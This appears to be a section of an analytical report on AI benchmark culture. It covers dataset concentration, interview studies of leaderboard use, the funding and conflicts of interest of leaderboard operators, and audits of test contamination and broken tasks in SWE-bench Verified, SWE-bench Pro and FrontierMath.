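Researchers were crowding onto a small number of datasets well before chatbots. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied this with Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 research tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality:

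G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, x̄ is the average xᵢ, and the sum runs over every pair of datasets in both orders. The Gini is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, the same as a task with four datasets where 70 papers used one and 10 papers used each of the others.

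After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the Gini coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language processing, the field that today's chatbots come from, and whether the coefficient rose or fell there depended on the details of the statistical model. The data include datasets that researchers used for training as well as testing. The estimates are good evidence that machine learning as a whole was concentrating on fewer datasets, but poor evidence of how fast language-model research is concentrating on fewer benchmarks now.

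*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) uses the same catalogue and finds a similar imbalance. The most popular 10% of language datasets had as many papers as the other 90% combined. Among language datasets whose first recorded results came in 2018, the top 22% accounted for half the papers. One plausible reason for the difference is that popular older datasets had had more time to gain users.

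Influence over benchmarks also seems to be concentrated in a few institutions. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that benchmark "authority" is far more unequal than model production, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 across 424 institutions. This figure isn't comparable with Koch and colleagues' 0.60, which measures inequality between datasets rather than institutions.

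Koch and colleagues suggest that researchers crowd onto the same datasets because building a new one takes a lot of time and money, a shared one makes results easy to compare, and a recognised one makes a new method look more credible. The wish for comparable results creates the same trap as in the payoff table for reporting a flawed benchmark. But researchers would also crowd onto a dataset that was better than the rest, and the Gini coefficient doesn't distinguish between these causes.

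### Eight researchers and their distrust

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. All eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Three of the researchers worked in natural language processing, two in human–computer interaction, two in systems and privacy, and one in another area. The sample consisted of six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and participants' contacts.

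Five of the eight people had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one said they had never checked a ranking. It therefore makes little sense to say that these five "continued" to use leaderboards despite their doubts.

The interview itself may have produced some of the doubts. To make the discussion concrete, the interviewer showed participants pictures of the main types of leaderboard. The interviewer also asked whether they knew that small changes in the data can reorder a ranking and, if they didn't, explained the finding and asked whether it changed their view. Someone who hears of leaderboards and their faults within the same hour will probably express some distrust, but this is quite different from the wariness a regular user has learned.

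Sadeghi and colleagues also give two sets of numbers that don't match. The text describes several attitudes as universal or nearly so, while their tally of what each person said is lower:

| Attitude or habit | Participants according to the text | Participants in the tally |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of leaderboards but still uses them | 8 | 6 |
| Uses rankings to narrow the choice of models | 8 | 3 |
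| Picks models by trying them out | 7 | 4 |
| Thinks there is no single best model | 8 | 6 |

The tally may use narrower definitions, but it counts only three people as using rankings to narrow their choice, and only three people knew more than a little about leaderboards beforehand. The claim that people keep using leaderboards they distrust therefore seems to be based on about three of the eight interviews.

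All eight participants preferred arena leaderboards to static ones, and the text and the tally agree on this. They liked that the prompts came from real users. Some also found benchmark scores meaningless, and one didn't understand what it meant for a model to get 68% or 72% on MMLU. But five raised the possibility that votes were manipulated, and one brought up the Llama 4 episode. They seem to have preferred arenas because a vote between two answers is easy to understand, not because the rankings are hard to rig. For participants new to leaderboards, the preference was also more or less a first impression.

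Rankings played a small part in how these researchers chose a model. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one put the share at 90%. Five chose partly on cost. Several stopped looking once they found a model that was good enough, then reused it in later projects. Leaderboards could still have influenced them indirectly, for example if a colleague recommended a model after seeing it at the top of a ranking, but Sadeghi and colleagues didn't trace where the recommendations came from.

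The three language-processing researchers said reviewers expected their papers to include a comparison with the leading models, a pressure that the researchers in human–computer interaction and systems did not describe. "I'm heavily biased with the literature because I need to compare," one of the three said. Another participant said reviewers asked why a paper hadn't used a larger model, although an academic budget couldn't cover one.

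This is first-hand evidence of the penalty that Branford and Kraft expected researchers to face if they ignored the usual benchmarks. But it comes from very few people, and the reviewers they described were asking for a particular *model*. Such requests push researchers towards a particular benchmark only indirectly, because the easiest way to compare models is to use the same benchmark as earlier papers. So a reviewer can help keep a flawed benchmark in use without having any opinion of it.

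### Practitioners who use scores to say no

Unfamiliarity is less of a problem in *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), because all 19 interviewees had either used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. They were based in the United States and worked in academia, industry research, product development or policy. The interviews took place in September 2024, before Meta's Llama 4 launch and the Chatbot Arena audit.

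Participants in every field were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but they differed in how much they would base decisions on the results. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress. People in product and policy work often found them inadequate for important decisions, and some said the same of their own internal tests. They usually complained that a benchmark's goal was vague or that its tasks didn't resemble the work the model would do.

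The academics sound more trusting of benchmarks than those Sadeghi and colleagues met, but the two groups were largely talking about different uses. A benchmark can be good enough to show that a field's models have improved over three years and still be a poor way to choose one for next week's experiment.

Hardy and colleagues also found that benchmarks more often led people to reject a model than to accept one. A low score could stop a deployment, even though a high score didn't guarantee it. For example, a law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts might start with 20 candidates, drop the 15 that score lowest on a public test, and try the other five on its own contracts. If one of the five has an inflated score, the trial will probably expose it, and the firm will have lost only a day or two of work. The firm therefore has no strong reason to stop using the test or to demand a better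 one.

The firm never notices the more serious mistake. If the flawed test underrates the model that is best at contracts, the firm drops that model along with 14 others and never tries it. Its trial of the remaining five goes well enough, so the test appears to have worked. Buyers who use benchmarks as a first filter will therefore tend to notice minor errors and miss more serious ones. This could be part of the reason regular users find a flawed benchmark acceptable, though Hardy and colleagues did not test that explanation.

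Hardy and colleagues offer a different explanation, drawn from research on why people adopt new technology. According to that research, adoption depends on whether people expect a tool to be useful, whether it is easy to use, whether others think they should use it, and whether their organisation supports it. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmarks do well on most of these but fall short on usefulness, which fits with people using scores they consider inadequate. Their case for social pressure is weaker because it rests mainly on how many publications and advertisements contain benchmark scores, which comes close to explaining the use of benchmarks by the fact that people use them.

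The two studies together cover 27 people, many of whom the researchers found through professional networks. Interviews like these are good for discovering reasons nobody had thought to ask about. They can't establish how many buyers drop a model because of a low score or how many ignore leaderboards, which would take a survey with a much larger and more representative sample.

### Between a published fault and later use

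Akhtar and colleagues counted what model developers put in their reports, while most of the interview evidence concerns people who choose between models or study them. The interviews therefore help explain why readers still look at benchmark scores, but are less useful for explaining why developers publish them. If readers use scores to decide which models to try, developers have good reason to supply them, whatever either side thinks of the test. Hardy and colleagues' finding about low scores supports this, but a buyer who rejects a model that scores 40% might still try one with no score from a company they trust.

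None of this work measured what happens to a benchmark's use after someone publishes a fault in it. Sadeghi and colleagues included a question in their interview guide about whether knowing that rankings are fragile changed how people used them, but they didn't check the self-reported answers against later choices.

Chatbot Arena's audit calls for a count of how many developers' reports mention the benchmark before and after its faults became public. Much of the material for such a count already exists, because Akhtar and colleagues collected the papers that documented each benchmark's faults, and developers' reports have release dates. The count should include a similar benchmark with no published fault, because use often falls with age anyway. Suppose 10 of 12 reports mention the faulty benchmark in the year before its fault becomes public and 6 of 12 in the year after, while mentions of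 the other benchmark fall from 10 to 7. Three of the faulty benchmark's four lost mentions would probably have been lost anyway, so the full drop would overstate the reaction to the fault.

Even if mentions didn't fall, that wouldn't prove developers had ignored the fault. A company can move a score from the first paragraph of its announcement to a long table at the back, and either placement would count as one mention.

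## Who pays for leaderboards and who gains from them

Several of the best-known leaderboard operators get some of their money from the companies they rank. Arena is the clearest case because it has announced its revenue and named some of its customers.

### Arena's customers

The founders of Chatbot Arena turned their university project into a company in April 2025 without a plan for making money. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they had no financial backing yet, and Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* mentioned charging model providers for evaluations as one option. Five months later, that option became the company's first product, AI Evaluations. According to LMArena, model developers and other businesses that buy it get an analysis of how the site's visitors judged a model, samples of the feedback behind it, and an agreed delivery date.

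The figures below come from the company's announcements, except for the October 2026 round, which *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported. The first valuation is an estimate based on LMArena's (2026) statement that the January valuation was nearly triple the earlier one.

| Date | New funding | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $600 million | none yet |
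| December 2025 to January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

Annualised revenue scales a short period's income up to a full year, so these figures imply about $2.5 million a month in December and $8.3 million a month in June. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use and have no fixed subscription. A developer may run many tests in the weeks before a launch and few afterwards, so annualising a busy month can overstate the year's revenue.

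Arena ranks some of its own customers. LMArena's press release names OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Roof and Drew, reporters at The Information, add Microsoft. Neither source gives the amounts these companies paid. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, thinks a few large customers supplied most of the early revenue, but it is inferring this from the speed of growth. The inference is plausible, since few companies reach $30 million in four months by selling to small firms.

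The developers also supply much of what attracts voters. Asplund writes in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that people vote for free because they get to try unreleased models, and that Arena sells the resulting rankings and analysis back to the developers. If the large developers stopped sending models for anonymous tests, Arena would probably lose visitors as well as fees.

None of this is evidence that a developer has bought a better rank. LMArena promised to evaluate every public model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and it has a strong business reason to keep that promise. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), its pitch is that companies spending millions on AI need a neutral third party to compare models. Those companies would have little use for the leaderboard if they learned that it sold ranks.

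The money is more likely to influence Arena's rules than to influence the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes a limit on private variants, which could now reduce Arena's sales. But Arena's published rules allowed private testing in March 2024, a year and a half before it charged for evaluations, so revenue can't explain why Arena adopted the practice, though it may help explain why it continues.

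Arena and OpenAI also have a less direct connection through Khosla Ventures, which co-led Arena's October round and was an early investor in OpenAI. An investor with money in both companies could gain if OpenAI ranked well, but it would also lose if Arena's reputation collapsed.

### Other operators and their customers

Vals, a company founded in 2024, charges model developers to test their models on secret tasks in law, finance and software. Inc. Russia reports that Vals raised $40 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in Arena. Rayan Krishnan, a co-founder of Vals, compares the fee to the one students pay the College Board to take the SAT, a US university entrance exam.

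The comparison leaves out how few customers a testing company may have. A company that depends on a dozen model developers would notice losing one, while the College Board would not notice if one student refused to pay. Design Arena, where people vote on designs made by AI, also gets most of its revenue from a small number of business customers and has about ten employees, according to Sacra. Leading AI developers pay it for private evaluations, data on people's preferences and benchmarking on launch day.

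Wohnig and colleagues use the credit-rating agency Moody's as an example of the oversight that AI lacks. The example is awkward because bond issuers pay Moody's to rate their bonds, and the big agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Wohnig and colleagues themselves propose charging entrants only for the computing their test uses. Because this fee would just cover costs, the tester would have much less reason to please anyone.

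Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of model performance, also sells market intelligence, strategic advice, data services and custom benchmarking, according to its page for businesses. Its customers are mainly enterprises adopting AI and AI companies that want private benchmarking, according to Summify's automated summary of an interview with the founders. If that is right, some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Income from enterprises should make losing a developer's business less damaging, but it is unclear how revenue divides between the two groups.

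A company can also contribute tests to a leaderboard that ranks it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, which measures how well AI agents find and fix security flaws. It combines three benchmarks, some contributed by partners. The launch partners include IBM and Nvidia, which both publish their own AI models. A developer that helps write a test knows which skills it measures and can prepare for them, even if no payment is involved.

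Scale AI mainly prepares and labels data for companies that train models, so its customers include companies it ranks. In June 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale. Three months later, Scale launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes from people in over 100 countries. The voters are unpaid but get free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month, a product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Scale may also intend the leaderboard to advertise its data business, though this is an inference.

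### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a non-profit, but it has taken money from a company whose models it tests. Epoch hired expert mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI paid for its creation. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and promoted the model's score on the benchmark. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until that announcement.

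OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. It had promised not to train on them, but only verbally.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded to the criticism in January 2025 by saying that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians, who deserved to know who might see their work. He promised that contributors to future projects would get clearer information about funding and access, but he did not rule out taking money from developers.

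Besiroglu also said that a separate set of problems, hidden from OpenAI, would let Epoch check the model's ability independently. If the hidden set is small, such a check can detect only large effects. Suppose a developer has seen 250 problems, another 50 are hidden, and its model solves about 25% of each set. The margin of error on the gap between the two scores is about 13 points. If access to the problems had raised the first score by 8 points, the comparison would probably not detect it.

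Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and o3 may well have earned its score, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that behaviour of this kind "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But a developer that promises not to train on the problems can still read them, see which areas of mathematics come up and what form the answers take, and train on other problems of the same kind. This would be training on the test task, and the hidden set would not expose it, because the preparation would help on the hidden problems too.

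An organisation might accept such a deal because expert mathematicians cost money, and a developer has both the money and a use for a hard test. Without OpenAI, Epoch might have produced a smaller benchmark or none at all. Disclosing the funding from the start would have let the mathematicians and readers decide how much it mattered.

### What a high rank is worth

The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks in launch announcements, which suggests that the ranks have commercial value. It also suggests that Arena's ranking kept much of its authority after the 2025 audit. However, the report is based on a journalist's impression rather than a count, and it doesn't show how many customers a rank brings in.

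Investors are another audience, since chief executives have quoted benchmark results to shareholders. Krishnan, who sells independent tests and so has an interest in their success, expects them to matter more as AI companies list on stock exchanges and have to justify themselves to investors.

Gordienko and colleagues state that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but they cite an earlier publication for this rather than measuring it themselves. Raman and colleagues have more direct evidence from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. They obtained daily token usage for 408 models between January 2025 and September 2026, and matched models covering 71.3% of total usage to Arena ratings.

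Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the observed usage. But 150 points is a wide range. The leader would be expected to win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points below it. Only about 56 points separated first place from 20th when Hays and colleagues wrote, so the range can easily include dozens of models. The result suggests that people mostly use models near the top, but it doesn't show that first place is worth much more than tenth.

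Raman and colleagues also found that usage was spreading out. They measured this with the effective number of models,

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is model i's share of usage. If four models have 25% each, N is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, N falls to 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models on OpenRouter grew 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers 2.7-fold.

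This is some evidence against the steep rewards assumed in several of the game models. If most customers moved to whichever model ranked first, usage should have stayed concentrated. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may try more of them than most people do. The data also include requests that software assigned to a model automatically. Token counts don't measure revenue either, since a cheap model can process a lot of text and earn very little.

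The data also do not show that rank causes usage. A model that is good at writing code would probably attract both votes and customers even if no customer looked at the leaderboard. A better test would use a change in the ranking that had nothing to do with the models. Arena's reweighting of battles in July 2025 is a possible case. If it moved some models up or down, researchers could check whether their usage changed in the same direction, which would suggest that customers were responding to the ranking itself.

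Developers' spending on benchmark scores is another sign of how much they value them. Wohnig and colleagues write that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. A company presumably expects a return worth at least what it spends, but some of that return may be technical, because its engineers also learn from the runs what the model can do. Payments to Arena are similarly hard to interpret, because a developer may buy an evaluation mainly to find its model's weaknesses and would have reason to do so even if Arena published no ranking.

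### The cost of testing independently

Raising a model's score is expensive, but developers know how to do it. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the method for doing so is much clearer than the method for creating meaningful benchmarks for the most capable models. An independent tester has to write good tasks and also pay for the computing.

The computing bill for a leaderboard grows quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent costs $2 to run on one task. A benchmark of 500 tasks then costs $1,000 per model, and a leaderboard of 20 models costs $20,000. Agents don't always get the same result twice, so a tester might run everything five times, which brings the total to $100,000. Halving the margin of error that comes from the choice of tasks would take four times as many tasks and raise the total to $400,000. The tester pays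 again whenever a change to the harness means rerunning every model.

A university group might find $100,000 once, but it would struggle to do so every few months. Testing quickly adds to the cost. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* says the company typically aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release, which requires staff and money to be ready at any time. Arena avoids paying people to judge answers, but it still has to run the models. Roof and Drew report that its January 2026 funding was partly for computing.

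AI developers and the companies that sell to them or to AI buyers can most easily afford regular testing. Taking a developer's money can be a practical way to fund a test that would otherwise not exist. The arrangement becomes a bigger problem if the developer can also see the questions in advance or decide which results to publish.

### Critics with something to sell

Many critics of leaderboards also have a financial interest. Surge AI, which sells evaluation by people it recruits and pays, has publicly attacked Arena for relying on visitors' quick judgements. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, counts the data companies Surge, Scale and Mercor as competitors "for the same dollar" in developers' budgets. When Scale launched its own voting leaderboard, it advertised a wider range of voters than on platforms that attract mostly technology enthusiasts, which may be a fair criticism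 of Arena but also served to promote Scale's product.

Cohere's involvement in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was a similar conflict of interest. A critic's conflict of interest is a good reason to ask for their data, but it matters less once outsiders can repeat the analysis, as they could with most of the paper's battle counts.

### Influence without revenue

Fees paid to leaderboard operators can't be the main reason that flawed leaderboards persist. Meta put its Arena rating in the Llama 4 launch post on 5 April 2025, when Arena was not yet a company and had nothing to sell. LMSYS had built Arena's audience while running it as a research project, and Arena started selling evaluations only after it had become influential.

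The static benchmark Math-500 stayed in use despite its known faults, even though nobody earns a fee when a developer reports a score on it. The concentration on a few datasets that Koch and colleagues measured also predates any business like Arena's.

Commercial backing doesn't guarantee that a leaderboard will last. Yupp, a startup where people compared answers from different models, raised $33 million and closed in March 2026. Arena still has a direct competitor in Design Arena, which had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, according to Sacra. The Next Web overstated how secure Arena's position is when it concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left.

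These cases are evidence against operators' income as the main reason flawed leaderboards stay in use, but not against developers' commercial motives. A company can gain customers by reporting a Math-500 score even though nobody charges for the test. The payoff table for reporting a flawed benchmark applies equally whether the operator is a business or a university.

Revenue probably matters more when people ask an operator to close its leaderboard. If developers stopped using Math-500, its creators would lose some attention but no sales. Investors value Arena at $3.1 billion, and customers pay for its evaluations. It can afford to repair a flawed ranking, but it has far more to lose than Math-500's creators if it retires one.

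## What happened when benchmarks were retired or repaired

In February 2026, OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create eighteen months earlier. This was a retirement, meaning a public decision that people should no longer use a benchmark to evaluate current models. OpenAI recommended a replacement but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

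### Building the Verified set

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. A model gets the bug report and the project's code, and edits the code to fix the bug. The benchmark then runs hidden tests to check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken, and the model has to pass them all.

SWE-bench's hidden tests came from the programmers who had originally fixed each bug, and some tests worked only with that fix. In one task, the bug report said that a function ignored a setting called "copy", but the hidden test required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had settled in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argued that tasks like this made models look less capable than they were.

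OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. It dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI then used 500 of the remaining tasks to create SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training, because the projects were public. So it knew from the first day about one of the two faults that later led to the benchmark's retirement, but the benchmark still became a standard part of model launches.

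### What the 59.4% measures

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the other seven had assorted problems.

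The 59.4% figure is the share of broken tasks among the 138 that OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. Broken tests are one reason a strong model fails, so this sample will contain a far higher share of broken tasks than the full benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark, which can't be right, because models could hardly score 80.9% if the tests rejected correct answers on most of the tasks.

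The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers were right, that is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. The tests on those can't be impossible to pass, since o3 passed them consistently, but some could accept a wrong fix.

An earlier paper, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gave a lower estimate, that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. Brand and Denain checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Their estimated range also allows for flaws in tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

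Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and 59.4%, because the margin of error on 14 out of 40 is about 15 points, which puts the top of the range near 50%. Brand and Denain looked at tasks that every leading entry had failed and say they judged strictly, both of which should have raised their figure. The most likely explanation is that reviewers disagree about how much a programmer can reasonably infer from a short bug report.

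If OpenAI's engineers were right, a model with no information about the hidden tests can solve at most about 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The best score was less than three points below that, so we would expect slow progress on the benchmark even if models were still improving quickly at real programming.

### Models that remembered the fixes

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

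OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to find a prompt that would get the other model to reveal it. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the fix itself. All three models reproduced details evidently from their training data. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited the fix for one task from the task's identifier alone.

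OpenAI published examples of contamination but not the number of contaminated tasks for each model, so it is unclear how many points contamination added and whether it helped some models more than others. If it helped them about equally, the ranking could still be sound, as ImageNet's was.

### A replacement with more broken tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, saying in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers were making the same change.

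OpenAI also audited Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the retraction to July 2026.

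These are shares of the whole public set, so they should be compared with 16.4%, not 59.4%. By its own counts, OpenAI had directed developers from a benchmark with at least one in six tasks broken to one with nearly one in three broken. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pro, because the Pro audit also counted tasks whose tests an incomplete fix can pass, which an audit of tasks that a model failed would rarely find. Without those tasks, the agents' figure for Pro falls to 23.3% and the engineers' to 24.7%, both still well above 16.4%.

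Models can pass some "broken" tasks. If they had failed every task that was broken in some other way, the best possible score on Pro would have been about 75% to 77%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least two dozen of those tasks. It could have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the fixes.

### Who stopped reporting

OpenAI could stop publishing its own scores, but it could only ask others to do the same. Three later launches give some idea of the response:

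| Launch | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | OpenAI had said in February that it no longer reported it | Reported, with a note about memorisation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, by May 2026) | Reported, with a footnote about memorisation | Reported, with the same footnote |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Not reported | Not reported |

The details for GPT-5.5's Pro score and Claude Opus 4.7 come from Ganhotra, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI followed its own advice both times, but Anthropic kept reporting Verified after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. This matches the payoff table for reporting a flawed benchmark, in which a developer that keeps reporting it gains when its rival stops. But three launches by two companies are very little evidence, and Anthropic may have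 kept the score because readers wanted to compare the new model with older ones.

OpenAI still reports some benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models. Its Astra page includes GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which all six models listed score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and ARC-AGI-1, on which five models score between 97.5% and 98.5%.

For coding, the page replaces the two SWE-bench sets with newer public benchmarks, an index from Artificial Analysis and a private set of database tasks. GPT-5.5's announcement had included another private test, "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which the model scored 73.1%. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't disclose anything about the test's contents or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders can't audit a private test the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro. Private tests may take over some of the role of retired public benchmarks, and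 their faults are much less likely to become public.

### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded. On 11 May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check the flags and released a second version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

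The errors had probably made the models look weaker than they were. In October 2025, according to the summaries on Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that less than 70% were within their reach. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers in the answer key.

Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary based on Epoch's posts. This is another case where a benchmark gave inaccurate scores but roughly the right order. Epoch also rescored some notable older models on the new version and kept the old version online, labeled "v1, old". Readers can still compare older and newer models if they check which version each score comes from.

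Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest, research-level set, stopped being useful soon after the repair. Epoch had corrected 12 of its 50 problems and removed seven. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% before the repair. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 97.6% on the new version, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. On 12 September, three months after the repair, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

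Epoch had announced a harder benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, eleven days earlier. It consists of 68 unsolved problems, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key to leak or get wrong, though someone could still mistranslate a problem into Lean.

A benchmark can also be too hard to compare most models. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the benchmark's calibre by August 2026. If most models solve none of its 68 problems and the best solves two, the benchmark can reveal a breakthrough but can't rank ordinary models.

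Epoch could repair FrontierMath because it controlled the benchmark and the main fault was in the answers. Deleting the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified would not repair it, because the fixes for the other 418 are still on the public internet, and correcting the benchmark can't undo models' memorisation of some of them.

### New contents under the same name

Artificial Analysis avoids retiring its Intelligence Index by changing the benchmarks in it. When one is saturated, the company can replace it and keep the index's name. OpenAI's launch page lists a score of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1. Days later, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, on which the same model scored 53. By late October, Lambert was writing about version 5.

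A buyer who saw only the two numbers might think the model had got worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also lost its lead over Astra, going from 4.5 points ahead on version 4.1.1 to a tie at 53 on version 4.3. Test settings could explain some of that difference, since OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of effort. Still, a 4.5-point lead on such an index can depend on which tests it includes that month.

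With this approach, nobody has to persuade developers to leave an old benchmark, and buyers don't have to learn a new name. It works as long as people quote the version number and compare only scores from the same version. If they leave out the number, as people often leave out Arena's rank spread, a chart of index scores over time will mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

### When a benchmark should go

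There is no agreed rule for when a fault is serious enough to retire a benchmark. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose seven criteria in *Deprecating Benchmarks*. The table applies them to SWE-bench Verified.

| Criterion | Meaning | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the ceiling | Best score 80.9%, against a practical ceiling of about 83.6% if OpenAI's audit is right |
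| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Found in all three models that OpenAI questioned |
| Statistical bias | The mix of items is lopsided and distorts scores | Nearly half the tasks come from one project, Django |
| Annotation errors | Many reference answers or labels are wrong | 5–10% of tasks according to Brand and Denain, at least 16.4% according to OpenAI |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved | Fixing bugs still matters, but about 90% of these fixes would take an engineer under an hour |
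| Invalidated assumptions | The design relied on something that is no longer true | The score is meant to reflect problem-solving, but models recall some of the fixes |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | No sign of this |

The case for retirement is strongest on contamination, errors and invalidated assumptions, and fairly strong on saturation. Statistical bias fits less well, because San Joaquin and colleagues use the term mainly for unbalanced answer categories, which can let a model score well on a test for rare faults by always answering "no fault". Semantic drift matters more for tests of language or social norms, where the right answer can change with usage.

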